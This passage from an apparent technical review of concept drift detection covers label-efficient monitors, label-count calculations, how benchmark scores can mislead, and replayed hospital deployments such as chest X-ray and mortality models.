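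These replies are reasonable for short streams, but a small violation can matter on a long one. Amoukou and colleagues compare the violation with their false alarm threshold of 0.2, but the tolerance, which was 0 in these experiments, is the more relevant comparison. The allowance for chance shrinks as data arrive. For a simple bound at the 5% level, it falls below 0.01 after about 15,000 inputs. With a large calibration set, a violation of 0.01 could then cause a false alarm. A tolerance of a few percentage points would prevent this, but the method would then miss small increases in error.

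The replies also do not address harmful shifts that the estimator misses. The estimator's output depends only on the input, so it flags the same scans before and after the hospital's new protocol and misses 420 additional errors a month. The experiments with removed groups do not test this problem, because the relation between inputs and labels did not change. The estimator's training data also seem to have included the groups missing from the deployed model's training data, so the estimator could learn in advance that the model would fail on them.

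### Detectors that need a few labels

Labelling every input is usually too expensive. The MD3 paper gives the example of detecting hate speech among 500 million tweets a day. Labelling 0.5% of them, at $1 for 50 tweets, would cost $50,000 a day and require about 350 people working 12 hours each. A small labelled sample can still reveal a change in P(Y|X), so several methods try to use as few labels as possible.

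Tan, Lee and Salehi (2019), in *Online Semi-Supervised Concept Drift Detection with Density Estimation*, label a random sample from each window. They train one classifier on the new labels and keep another that has learned from earlier windows. They compare the two classifiers' estimates of how likely each label is for each value of a feature. A large difference indicates real drift, even if the inputs have not changed. Random selection avoids a bias towards uncertain inputs, which matters because a model can be confidently wrong. But false alarms become more common as the share of labels falls, so the method reduces its sensitivity when labels are scarce. One of the paper's main illustrations uses labels for 60% of the data, which would be unrealistic in many deployments.

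CDSeer, a method by Pham and colleagues, groups recent inputs with DBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, and experts label a few inputs from each cluster. The method spreads these labels to nearby inputs and trains a second classifier, the inspector, on the result. The deployed model and the inspector both label each new input, and a detector such as DDM raises an alarm if they disagree too often. The published pseudocode counts agreements instead of disagreements, but the paper's equation is correct.

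After the hospital's new protocol, a few expert labels from the cluster of small shadows would be enough to train the inspector to classify most of those scans as diseased. It would then disagree with the deployed model on about half of all scans. Using clusters this way works well if nearby inputs usually have the same label. If a cluster contains both healthy and diseased scans, the labels spread across it may be wrong.

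CDSeer is meant to need labels for at most 1% of the data, but its cluster settings do not ensure this. Each cluster must contain at least 1% of the window's inputs, so there can be up to about 100 clusters. In a window of 1,000 inputs, labeling one input from each of 100 clusters would mean labeling 10% of the data. When DBSCAN does not find useful clusters, CDSeer uses k-means with one cluster per 100 inputs, which meets the limit if experts label one input from each cluster.

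Pham and colleagues tested CDSeer on eight datasets, including private data from the telecommunications company Ericsson. On the Ericsson data, they report 57.1% higher precision than ECHO, an earlier method, with 99% fewer labels. They also claim higher recall overall.

Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), the method by Zhang and colleagues, combines a few true labels with many artificial ones. A second model labels the inputs that have no true label, and the true labels correct for its mistakes. In the simplest version, the estimated error is

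error on unlabelled inputs by artificial labels + (error on labelled inputs by true labels − error on the same inputs by artificial labels)

For example, the artificial labels might imply an error rate of 12% on 1,500 unlabelled inputs and 11% on 100 labelled ones. If the true error rate on those 100 is 16%, the corrected estimate is 12 + (16 − 11) = 17%.

This is a strong answer to the objection about error estimators, because the corrected estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, as long as the labelled inputs are a random sample. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise, but PPRM can give that model less weight if its past labels agreed poorly with the true ones. PPRM uses the same kind of time-uniform bounds as Podkopaev and Ramdas, so it also limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

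PPRM saved a modest number of true labels in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs and provided 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error passed the tolerance at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only true labels did so at about step 800. The artificial labels therefore saved about 40 of the 200 true labels that the second test needed after the error passed the tolerance. A label-free monitor raised no alarm during the experiment.

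PPRM was also tested on a language model answering questions that became harder partway through. The average loss passed the tolerance at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500 on average, compared with 530 when using true labels alone. When GPT-4.1 provided the artificial labels and the weight was adaptive, PPRM's average fell to step 450. Unless stated otherwise, these tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a monitor that triggers expensive retraining. A stricter limit would make every method slower to raise an alarm.

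### How many labels a rise from 10% to 15% takes

The number of labels needed depends on the size of the rise, the false alarm rate and the required chance of detection. Suppose that the model's normal error rate is exactly 10% and an operator labels a random sample of new inputs. For one check at a fixed time, the number of labels is approximately

n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

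where p₀ is 0.10 and p₁ is 0.15. The values z_α and z_β come from the normal distribution. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.645 and 0.842, so

n = [ (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 253

Other requirements give these numbers of labels:

| False alarm rate | 80% chance of detection | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 253 | 362 | 468 |
| 1% | 399 | 535 | 661 |

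A simple Hoeffding bound needs about 2,400 labels instead of 468 to achieve a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, because it doesn't account for the low variance at a 10% error rate. This is why Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer bounds that adapt to the variance.

In practice, the normal error rate is also an estimate. If it comes from an old sample of the same size as the new one, a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection require about 540 labels in each sample. A tolerance also raises the number of labels needed. To show that the error has risen by more than 2 percentage points, the test must distinguish 15% from 12%, which takes about 775 new labels even if the normal rate is known. With a tolerance of 5 points, a rise to exactly 15% counts as harmless, and the test should raise an alarm at most 5% of the time, however many labels it uses.

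The betting test can check after every label. If the error rate is 15% from the start, each label multiplies the stake by a geometric mean of about 1.012, and the stake reaches 20 after about 255 labels. This is close to the 253 labels for a single check, but the betting test will eventually detect the rise with near certainty.

If the rise comes after a long stable period, the stake will have shrunk and will take longer to recover. Starting a new bet at every label avoids this delay. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 labels between false alarms, the monitor raises an alarm only when a stake reaches 10,000, which takes about 765 labels after the rise. At 10 labels a day, that is about 11 weeks.

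Artificial labels can shorten the wait somewhat. If the errors they imply have a correlation of 0.5 with the true errors, and there are 15 unlabelled inputs for each labelled one, a single check needs about 194 true labels instead of 253. Larger increases in error take far fewer labels to detect. At the same 5% false alarm rate, about 20 true labels give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30%. Collecting them takes two days at 10 labels a day.

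## What benchmarks show about reliability

Developers usually test a new detector on streams they chose themselves, often after tuning it on the same data. Benchmark rankings should be more trustworthy because every detector runs on the same streams under the same rules. They still depend heavily on the scoring rule, and the choice of rule depends on whether anyone knows when the data changed.

### Scores for changes with known dates

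INSECTS, a group of data streams that record the wingbeats of insects in a trap, is one of the few sources of real data with known changes. Wingbeat frequency depends on temperature, so ordering the recordings by temperature can produce drift at exactly known points in the stream.

Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, use four measures for such a stream:

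- The missed detection rate (MDR) is the share of changes that pass without an alarm before the next change.
- The mean time to detection (MTD) is the average number of items between a change and its first alarm.
- The mean time between false alarms (MTFA) is the average number of items from one false alarm to the next. A repeated alarm for the same change counts as false.
- The mean time ratio (MTR) combines these into one number:

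MTR = (MTFA / MTD) × (1 − MDR)

For example, a detector that finds four of five changes, with an average delay of 100 items and a false alarm every 5,000 items, has an MTR of 5,000/100 × 0.8 = 40. To be worth running, a detector has to score well above 2, because a timer that raises an alarm every n items without using the data scores about 2. The timer's average delay is n/2 and its false alarms are about n items apart, so n cancels out.

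The ratio is undefined when a detector raises fewer than two false alarms, so an almost perfect detector gets no score. A detector can also miss most of the changes and still score highly if its false alarms are rare enough.

### The accuracy of a retrained classifier

The drift times in most natural data streams are unknown. Researchers therefore attach a classifier to the detector, reset the classifier after each alarm, and use its accuracy to judge the detector. They nearly always use test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. For each item, the classifier predicts the label, receives the true label, and then learns from the item. Its accuracy is the share of correct predictions over the whole stream.

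Prequential evaluation makes good use of the data because it uses every item first to test the classifier and then to train it. But it requires the true label of every item immediately, even if the detector uses no labels. The classifier also keeps learning between alarms, so unlike a fixed model in deployment, it partly recovers from drift without the detector's help.

Gower-Winter and colleagues call it a fallacy to infer from higher accuracy that a detector has found real drift. Good detection may improve accuracy, but so may anything else that causes more retraining.

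### Why frequent alarms raise accuracy

The Electricity stream shows how much dependence between successive labels can raise accuracy. Each of its 45,312 records is labelled by whether the price went up or down. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the inputs and repeats the last label, and it was right 84.8% of the time. The more common label makes up 57.4% of the stream, so if successive labels were independent, the rule would be right only about 51% of the time (0.574² + 0.426²).

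This dependence between neighbouring labels, called autocorrelation, makes frequent resets useful. Suppose 20 "up" labels arrive in a row. A classifier that has already learned from 10,000 items, half of them "up", now estimates the frequency of "up" at 50.1%. A classifier reset at the start of the run has been trained only on "up" labels, so it will strongly favour predicting "up". A detector that raises many alarms keeps the classifier trained on only recent items, which helps on such a stream whether or not the alarms correspond to drift.

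On the Electricity dataset, naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent, was 76.3% accurate without resets. Its accuracy rose to 86.3% when it was reset every 60 items and 86.7% when it was reset at each IBDD alarm, so the detector barely improved on a fixed schedule. DriftGAN's accuracy on Electricity was 79.9%, lower than that of simply predicting the previous label each time.

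Repeating the last label also works well on streams other than Electricity. On Forest Covertype, it was right 91.4% of the time, more often than any of the other 21 methods that Gower-Winter and colleagues tried. Lukats and colleagues found that it was right about 90% of the time on Outdoor Objects, which has 40 labels. DriftGAN's tree was 62.6% accurate on the same stream.

Some researchers report Cohen's kappa instead of accuracy. If a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guesses with the same label frequencies, then

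κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa corrects for unequal label frequencies but not for autocorrelation. On the Electricity stream, repeating the last label still gives a kappa of 0.69. Kappa is more helpful on a stream such as Ozone, where 92.3% of the items have the same label. A sophisticated forest model was also 92.3% accurate there, but its kappa was only 0.04.

Another alternative, lift-per-drift, divides the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms:

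lift-per-drift = (accuracy with the detector − accuracy of the baseline) / number of alarms

Lukats and colleagues found that this overcorrects and favours detectors that raise very few alarms. Their choice of baseline makes the problem worse. The baseline tree stops learning after the first 1,000 items, while the tree with the detector keeps learning. Suppose the baseline is 20% accurate and continuous learning alone would reach 50%. A detector that raises one useless alarm could then score nearly 0.30, while one that raises ten useful alarms and brings accuracy to 60% would score 0.04.

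This seems to have affected the results. On an INSECTS stream with slowly changing temperature, D3's best lift-per-drift was 0.36. No detector's tree was more than about 57% accurate on that stream, so D3 must have raised only one alarm in at least some of its runs.

### Seven detectors that use only inputs

Lukats and colleagues started from 61 publications and found only ten algorithms that needed no labels at any stage and were described in enough detail. They dropped NN-DVI and UCDD, which were too slow in their implementations, and EDFS, whose results depended mostly on a random choice of features. They ran the other seven on 11 real streams, trying 16 to 72 combinations of settings for most detectors.

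The table shows each detector's best result. The changes and delays come from the only stream with known change dates, an INSECTS stream of 52,848 items with five abrupt changes. The last two columns count the streams, out of 11, on which the detector came first or tied for first.

| Detector | Main method | MTR | Missed changes | Delay (items) | First in accuracy | First in lift-per-drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
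| D3 | classifier separates old from new | 104.6 | 3 of 5 | 92 | 2 | 4 |
| BNDM | Bayesian test on each feature | 33.7 | 0 of 5 | 146 | 2 | 0 |
| SPLL | likelihood under a mixture of normal distributions | 31.2 | 1 of 5 | 133 | 2 | 4 |
| CSDDM | statistical tests within k-means clusters | 10.6 | 0 of 5 | 220 | 2 | 0 |
| OCDD | share of outliers | 7.9 | 1 of 5 | 340 | 0 | 2 |
| IBDD | squared difference between windows | 7.0 | 2 of 5 | 211 | 5 | 0 |
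| UDetect | average standard deviation of the features | 4.7 | 1 of 5 | 248 | 2 | 2 |

D3 has by far the highest MTR, although it missed three of the five changes. Its false alarms were 20,664 items apart on average, so the stream had room for only two or three, and the score depends on where they happened to fall. BNDM found all five changes, which many operators would prefer, but it raised a false alarm about every 4,900 items, or roughly ten in total.

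Even these results are optimistic, because Lukats and colleagues picked each detector's best settings using the known dates. An operator would have to choose the settings without knowing those dates.

The rankings also differ between accuracy and MTR. IBDD came first in accuracy on five streams but second to last in MTR. It can signal again immediately after an alarm, while the other detectors must first refill their windows, so it can reset the classifier more often. Across the settings of D3, SPLL and UDetect, MTR and accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.33 to −0.47), so settings that detected the real changes well tended to give a less accurate classifier. This correlation is direct evidence against using accuracy to rank detectors, though it comes from a single stream.

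Lukats and colleagues report that the D3 developers' code uses cross-validation, so it avoids the flaw in the published pseudocode. In their study, OCDD with the default settings of its one-class model signaled drift at regular intervals in 38% of runs. These runs often used the recommended thresholds of 20% or 30% outliers.

On two artificial streams with 30 abrupt changes each, BNDM and SPLL found every change with at most one false alarm. These detectors can therefore work well when changes are sudden and the data are stable between them. Lukats and colleagues did not score gradual drift against known dates, because it is unclear which moment of a long transition an alarm should match.

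### The Window Dilemma experiment

Gower-Winter and colleagues chose D3 and IBDD for their own experiment because both had done well in that benchmark. They also included DDM and ADWIN, which monitor errors. The 11 streams they used were real or partly real, contained 1,600 to 581,012 items each, and included Electricity, Forest Covertype, two INSECTS streams, weather records and keystroke timings. They left all 22 methods at their default settings.

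Each detector was paired with naive Bayes and with a Hoeffding tree, and the classifier was reset after each alarm. For comparison, the same classifiers were reset on a schedule, usually every 60 items. The tests also included several random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Two of them used ordinary batch learning and retrained from scratch at fixed intervals, one on the latest items and the other on all items so far.

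The D3 and IBDD pairings had median ranks of 9 to 15. The two retrained forests had median ranks of 3 and 4, and two online forests, which learn from each item as it arrives, had ranks of 2 and 3. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than drift detection, and ask what purpose a detector serves if keeping the data and retraining works so well.

These ranks reflect both the detector and the classifier. Comparing methods that use the same classifier separates the two effects. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy over the 11 streams, calculated from the published results.

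| When the classifier starts afresh | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 58.1 | 66.7 |
| On a schedule | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| At each DDM alarm | 64.2 | 69.9 |
| At each ADWIN alarm | 63.7 | 68.9 |
| At each IBDD alarm | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| At each D3 alarm (logistic regression) | 64.1 | 68.5 |
| At each D3 alarm (Hoeffding tree) | 66.9 | 71.5 |

Adding the best detector to the Hoeffding tree gained about 5 points, while replacing the tree with an Aggregated Mondrian Forest, an online forest with no detector, gained about 14. The difference between ranks of 9 to 15 and ranks of 2 to 4 therefore comes mostly from using a forest instead of a single weak classifier.

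In the same table, the best detector, the stronger version of D3, beat scheduled resets on eight of the 11 streams when used with the Hoeffding tree, and by nearly 20 points on both INSECTS streams. But the schedule suited this classifier badly, because it reset the tree every 60 items. A Hoeffding tree normally collects about 200 items before it considers its first split, so the tree never split. With naive Bayes, which doesn't have this problem, only the stronger version of D3 had a higher mean than the schedule.

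Retraining clearly helps. A forest trained once on the first 100 items averaged 59.7%, compared with 76.8% for one retrained regularly on recent items and 78.4% for one retrained on all past items. Part of this gain comes from having more data, since 100 items is a tiny training set. Keeping old data usually helped, but on the INSECTS stream with abrupt changes, training only on recent items gave 69.8%, compared with 63.2% for training on all past items.

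The study does not compare the batch forest retrained when a detector raises an alarm with the same forest retrained equally often on a schedule, so it cannot isolate the value of the alarm. The Adaptive Random Forest, one of the online forests, uses detectors to replace failing trees. It averaged 79.9%, about the same as the Mondrian forest's 80.4%, but the two forests also differ in other ways.

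Much of the online forests' advantage came from getting labels immediately. When Gower-Winter and colleagues updated them only as often as the batch forests, the Adaptive Random Forest's mean fell from 79.9% to 74.5%. The drop was largest on Forest Covertype, from 89.4% to 69.7%. Updates there came only every 5,000 items, so the forest could no longer use the most recent labels.

### The cost of retraining without a detector

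Periodic retraining is a strong baseline if labels are free. The batch forests in this experiment used the label of every item, whereas a detector could in principle limit labelling to the periods after an alarm, a saving that accuracy does not measure.

Fellicious, Wendlinger and colleagues (2024), in *SUDS*, propose a score that takes labels into account. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracy ψ and the share ε of items that never needed a label:

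score = 2ψε / (ψ + ε)

A method that is 80% accurate after labelling 30% of the items scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 / 1.5 ≈ 0.75, while one that is 85% accurate but needs every label scores 0. The score makes the trade-off between accuracy and labelling visible, but weighting them equally is arbitrary. The costs of a missed fraud and an hour of an expert's time vary between deployments. An operator who knows these costs could replace the formula with the expected cost of errors, labels and retraining.

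SUDS chooses training items after an alarm, and its developers tested it with D3 and OCDD. It selects recent items that seem to belong to the new distribution, so that the classifier does not train on a mixture of old and new. This suited data with gradual changes but not clean, abrupt ones. On one artificial stream with abrupt changes, accuracy fell by more than 20 points with D3 and by nearly 72 points with OCDD. A score for the whole system therefore depends on how it chooses training items after an alarm, as well as on how it detects drift.

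### Whether drift detection is ill-posed

A problem is ill-posed if the available data do not determine its answer. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe drift detection as ill-posed partly because of what they call the window dilemma. For example, if a mean climbs steadily from 0 to 10, a detector that compares the two halves of the period measures a rise of only 5.

If the mean climbs steadily from 0 to 10, the averages before and after a split are 5 apart wherever the split falls. For example, with a split nine tenths of the way through, the older part averages 4.5 and the newer part 9.5. Comparing windows that do not touch would capture much more of the change, because the first and last tenths of the period average 0.5 and 9.5.

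The example shows that windows can distort the estimated size of a drift, but Gower-Winter and colleagues do not claim that a detector would miss the drift. The noise in their example has a standard deviation of 1, so a difference of 5 would be easy to detect.

Drift is fundamentally hard to detect because every item may come from a different distribution, and one item reveals very little about the distribution it came from. The readings 0, 1, 0, 1 could come from a stable process that produces each value half the time, or from one that changes at every step. A detector therefore has to assume that the distribution stays roughly the same within a window, and the data cannot fully confirm this.

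They also argue that alarms on a natural stream usually can't be checked, because its true drift dates are unknown. This is a good reason to distrust detector rankings based on such streams. However, researchers can test a detector by planting changes in the data, and they can use true labels to check whether the model has become less accurate.

The criticism that drift detection is ill-posed therefore applies to only some questions. A natural stream may have no definite number of drifts or definite moment at which each began. But whether two chosen windows come from the same distribution is well defined, and a statistical test can check this with a known false alarm rate if the items within each window are independent and the distribution is stable. Whether a model's average error has risen above a limit is also well defined, and it matters more to an operator. Gower-Winter and colleagues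 say that their findings do not make detection pointless. They want methods that identify where and how the data changed, not only whether it did.

### Four kinds of planted drift

Cerqueira and colleagues address the problem of unknown dates by planting changes in real data. They took seven real streams and shuffled each one to remove any existing drift. They then introduced one change at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through, and repeated this 50 times for each stream and kind of drift. There were four kinds:

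- Feature permutation rearranges the columns of every item, as if someone had connected the sensors in the wrong order.
- Feature filtering removes all items in which one feature is above its earlier median.
- Class prior drift randomly removes items with one label, which makes that label rarer.
- A label swap gives every item of one class the label of another and leaves the inputs unchanged.

Each change was either abrupt or gradual. An alarm counted as correct if it came between the start of the change and a deadline 500 to 2,500 items after the change was complete. The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

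Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors with a Hoeffding tree. They chose each detector's settings using six of the streams and tested it on the seventh, to avoid tuning it on its own test data. This is fairer than reporting the best of many settings on each stream. The table gives the average F1 for abrupt drift for seven of the detectors.

| Detector | What it monitors | Feature permutation | Feature filtering | Class prior | Label swap |
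|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | errors | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | errors | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ABCD | errors | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ADWIN | errors | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | errors | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| STUDD | how well a second model imitates the classifier | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| ABCD(X) | inputs | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors. Cerqueira and colleagues recommend them when the type of drift is unknown, although both need labels soon after each prediction. Gradual drift was harder for most detectors.

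The low scores partly reflect the benchmark's design. A detector that raises one correct alarm and three false ones has an F1 of 0.4, yet three false alarms in 100,000 items would be acceptable in many deployments. The scores are easier to judge against a simple timer that raises alarms at regular intervals. When the drift is abrupt, the period in which an alarm counts as correct covers about 5.5% of the items on average over the seven streams, so the timer would have a precision of about 0.055, perfect recall and an F1 of about 0.10. DDM's F1 of 0.09 on label swaps is no better than the timer's.

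One detector, GMA, behaved much like a timer. It found nearly every change, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. On gradual label swaps, a timer's precision would be higher, at about 11%, because the period in which an alarm counts as correct is longer. Only SEED, STEPD and ABCD exceeded that precision.

The results for ABCD(X), the version of ABCD that uses only inputs, are the most relevant to a monitor without labels. ABCD(X) detected abrupt feature permutation almost perfectly, and did better than every detector that used errors. As expected, it never detected label swaps, because they don't change the inputs.

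Its failure on feature filtering is more surprising. This drift removes the upper half of a feature's range, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on that feature would find a gap of about 0.5 between the two distributions. ABCD(X) instead monitors the error from rebuilding compressed inputs. The items that remain after filtering are ordinary, so ABCD(X) still rebuilds them well. OCDD and other detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs have the same weakness. The framework's general conclusion that unsupervised detectors do better on feature changes therefore holds for ABCD(X) only for permutation.

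Shuffling removes the autocorrelation that distorts accuracy scores. But dependence between successive readings also causes many of the false alarms in deployment, so false alarm rates from shuffled streams are likely to be too low. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling removes temporal structure and that they assume labels are available immediately.

The classifier affects these results too. On Electricity with swapped labels, ADWIN's F1 was 0.19 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.68 with OzaBoost, which combines several trees. The Page-Hinkley test went from 0.02, almost the lowest score, to 0.78, which tied for second place. This is a large exception to the ranking that Cerqueira and colleagues describe as largely stable across classifiers.

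### A fixed classifier for comparing detectors

In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) treat dependence on the classifier as the main problem. They compared three detectors on an artificial stream with gradual drift, using the errors from three classifiers. The table gives the MTR.

| Classifier | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
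| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

DDM was the best of the three with naive Bayes, where it raised a false alarm every 238,000 items, and the worst with a Hoeffding tree, where it raised one every 1,400. A benchmark that uses only one classifier could therefore rank DDM first or last, depending on the classifier.

Iovine and colleagues use a simple classifier called Sliding Heatmap to supply the errors for every detector. It divides the input space into a grid and counts the labels in each cell over the last W items. For a new item, it predicts the most common label in that item's cell. If the cell is empty, it uses the neighbouring cells, and if those are empty too, it guesses at random, using a fixed seed. After an abrupt change, it takes exactly W items to replace all the old data, so they count an alarm as correct only within W items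 of the change.

They also separate repeated alarms from false ones. If a detector signals three times within that period, the first alarm is a true detection and the other two do not count. The overall score multiplies three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

M₁ = share of changes found × (1 − share of false alarms) × (1 − average delay / W)

The share of false alarms excludes repeated alarms. A detector that finds eight of ten changes, raises eight false alarms and takes a quarter of the permitted time scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30. Unlike MTR, this score has an upper limit and is defined for a detector that raises no false alarms.

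Iovine and colleagues tested ten error-monitoring detectors on 16 INSECTS and artificial streams with nine versions of Sliding Heatmap. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms. DDM and the Page-Hinkley test raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. SEED's results were among the most consistent across versions of Sliding Heatmap, but it also raised many false alarms. Scores were generally lower for gradual drift, as in the experiments with planted changes.

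The Page-Hinkley test did much better in the study by Iovine and colleagues than in the one by Cerqueira and colleagues, who found it ineffective even after tuning. The two studies used different classifiers, streams and scores, and Iovine and colleagues kept every detector at its default settings. It is unclear which of these differences explains the disagreement, so an operator should test detectors on the deployed model before relying on either ranking.

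Using the same classifier with every detector makes the comparison cleaner, but that classifier does not represent an operator's model. Sliding Heatmap discards old data by design, so its errors rise after a change and then fall as it relearns. A deployed model that nobody retrains keeps making the new errors, which gives a detector much longer to find them. Iovine and colleagues present the framework as a way to study detectors in isolation and leave the classifier's effect for separate study.

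### GAN and clustering detectors in the benchmarks

None of these benchmarks includes a detector based on a GAN or on density-based clustering. The seven detectors that Lukats and colleagues tested come closest. Of these, CSDDM clusters data with k-means, which is not density-based, and SPLL estimates density with a mixture of normal distributions but does not search for new dense groups. Among detectors that need no labels, Gower-Winter and colleagues tested only D3 and IBDD, and Cerqueira and colleagues tested only ABCD(X) and STUDD. Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 methods, of which D3 is the most similar to a GAN detector because it also trains a discriminator.

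Lukats and colleagues excluded deep-learning detectors that did not meet their criteria, and many publications lacked the detail needed to implement a method faithfully, so the omission of these methods does not mean that they failed. SUDS mentions a GAN detector as related work but tests only D3 and OCDD, which had public code and datasets. Training a GAN also takes a lot of computation, and testing dozens of settings on 11 streams multiplies it.

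The evidence for the reliability of GAN and density-based drift detectors comes from their developers' own tests. DriftGAN's tests relied on the accuracy of a retrained classifier, and autocorrelation in the data can inflate that accuracy.

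## What monitoring has shown in hospitals and other working systems

Benchmarks mostly use changes that researchers inserted or streams whose true drift dates are unknown. Hospital records contain real changes, and staff can often identify the cause. Most of the evidence comes from replays and simulations, in which researchers run a detector over stored records and note when it would have raised an alarm. Nobody acts on these alarms, so a replay cannot show whether they would have helped. Reports from live deployments are rarer, but they describe what staff did after an alarm.

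### Chest X-rays before and during the first COVID-19 wave

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, replayed 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The deployed model was a network that recognises 14 findings, none of which is COVID-19. A text-mining program extracted the true labels from the radiologists' reports.

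They tried three detectors, all using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a permutation test. One compared 512 numbers from an autoencoder, another compared the model's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two. For the COVID-19 test, each window held 500 images from about 30 days, and a 30-day gap separated the reference window from the test window.

The combined detector signaled drift at the start of the first wave and again at its end, though with a delay. The second alarm makes sense because the reference window had slid forward and by then held pandemic images. Meanwhile, the model's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed.

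Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor indicator of drift, but the same result means that the shift did not measurably harm the model's average performance on its 14 findings. The alarm could still have been useful for patients with the new disease, which none of the labels covered. But in this case radiologists could easily see both the new pattern in the lungs and the drop in other kinds of patients.

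Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts by adding extra patients from one group to test windows of 4,000 images. The combined detector signaled drift when extra patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the window, but extra patients over 65 had to make up 30%. Part of this gap arises because the two groups started with different shares. Only 6% of all patients were aged 18 to 35, so the extra 5% raised their share to about 11%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, so the extra 30% raised their share only to 73%. Starting shares do not explain why the detectors found extra inpatients (57% of all patients) more easily than extra outpatients (19%), and the researchers have no firm explanation.

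The detector missed large changes when the window was small. With 500 images, it never found an increase in male patients, even when extra men made up half of the window. With 4,000 images, it found the increase once extra men made up 40%, which is a rise from 50% to 70% male if half of the usual patients are men. Trillium produced about 4,000 suitable images a month, so a smaller hospital might need many months to fill a window of that size.

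### Simulated changes in retinal screening

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale. They then simulated a shift by replacing images from the mixed population with images from a single group.

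The table compares the network's performance on each group with how often two detectors flagged the change. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing referral that the network identified. The classifier test is a classifier two-sample test, and the kernel test is MMD with a learned kernel. Each test used 1,000 training images and 500 test images from both the old and the new population.

| New images | Accuracy of grades | Sensitivity | Classifier test detects | Kernel test detects |
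|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as before | 0.87 | 0.66 | about 5% | about 5% |
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 0.84 | 0.82 | 100% | 100% |
| Only images of the lowest usable quality | 0.84 | 0.66 | 100% | 42% |
| Only women | 0.88 | 0.66 | 4% | 18% |

The classifier test detected the shift to women only when it had about 30,000 training images, and then in 79% of trials. Missing this shift would have done little harm, because the network worked about equally well for women. The shift to patients with other eye diseases was easy to detect, and it raised the network's sensitivity but lowered the accuracy of its grades.

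A shift to white patients only would have been more harmful, because sensitivity for that group was 0.54. The classifier and kernel tests both detected this shift every time with 100 training images. Sensitivity was lowest for Native American patients, at 0.50, but this is based on only 261 test images, most of which showed no disease that needed referral.

A third method ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the network's outputs with a Bonferroni correction. It usually detected fewer shifts than the classifier test but does not need training on deployment data. All these results are for a complete change of population. When Koch and colleagues weakened the change in image quality, every method detected it less often.

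### Predictions of death in seven Toronto hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) replayed the records of 143,049 patients from 2010 to 2020. A model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector needed no labels because it applied MMD to the model's outputs. The researchers later used the recorded deaths to check whether shifts had made the predictions worse.

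At one hospital, the detector signaled drift after changes in the number of D-dimer and BNP blood tests, which doctors use to investigate blood clots and heart failure. The model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, so the change mattered for at least one group. The detector found no shift when two other hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test.

The detector found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. With 14-day windows, it signaled drift in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. The longer comparison probably diluted a short change.

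Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model after alarms and report better results than with retraining at fixed intervals. With the best settings, which used 1,000 hospital stays to test for drift and the latest 60 days of data for retraining, they report an AUC 0.44 higher than that of a model that never changed. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56. The 0.44 is probably an error or measures something else, because elsewhere the paper reports model scores between 0.75 and 0.87 for the diagnostic groups listed.

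### Feature changes that do not affect predictions

A detector that monitors a network's internal features can raise an alarm even if no prediction changes. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with two public chest X-ray networks. The last layer of each network computes its outputs z from the features h as

z = Wh + b

The last layer of each network computed its outputs as Wh + b, where h is a vector of 1,024 features. Adding a change δ to the features leaves every output the same if Wδ = 0. The layer responded to only 11 independent directions, so the features could move in the other 1,013 without affecting any output. Badea and colleagues shifted the features in such directions six times. A detector that monitored the features raised an alarm every time, while one that monitored five of the outputs never did.

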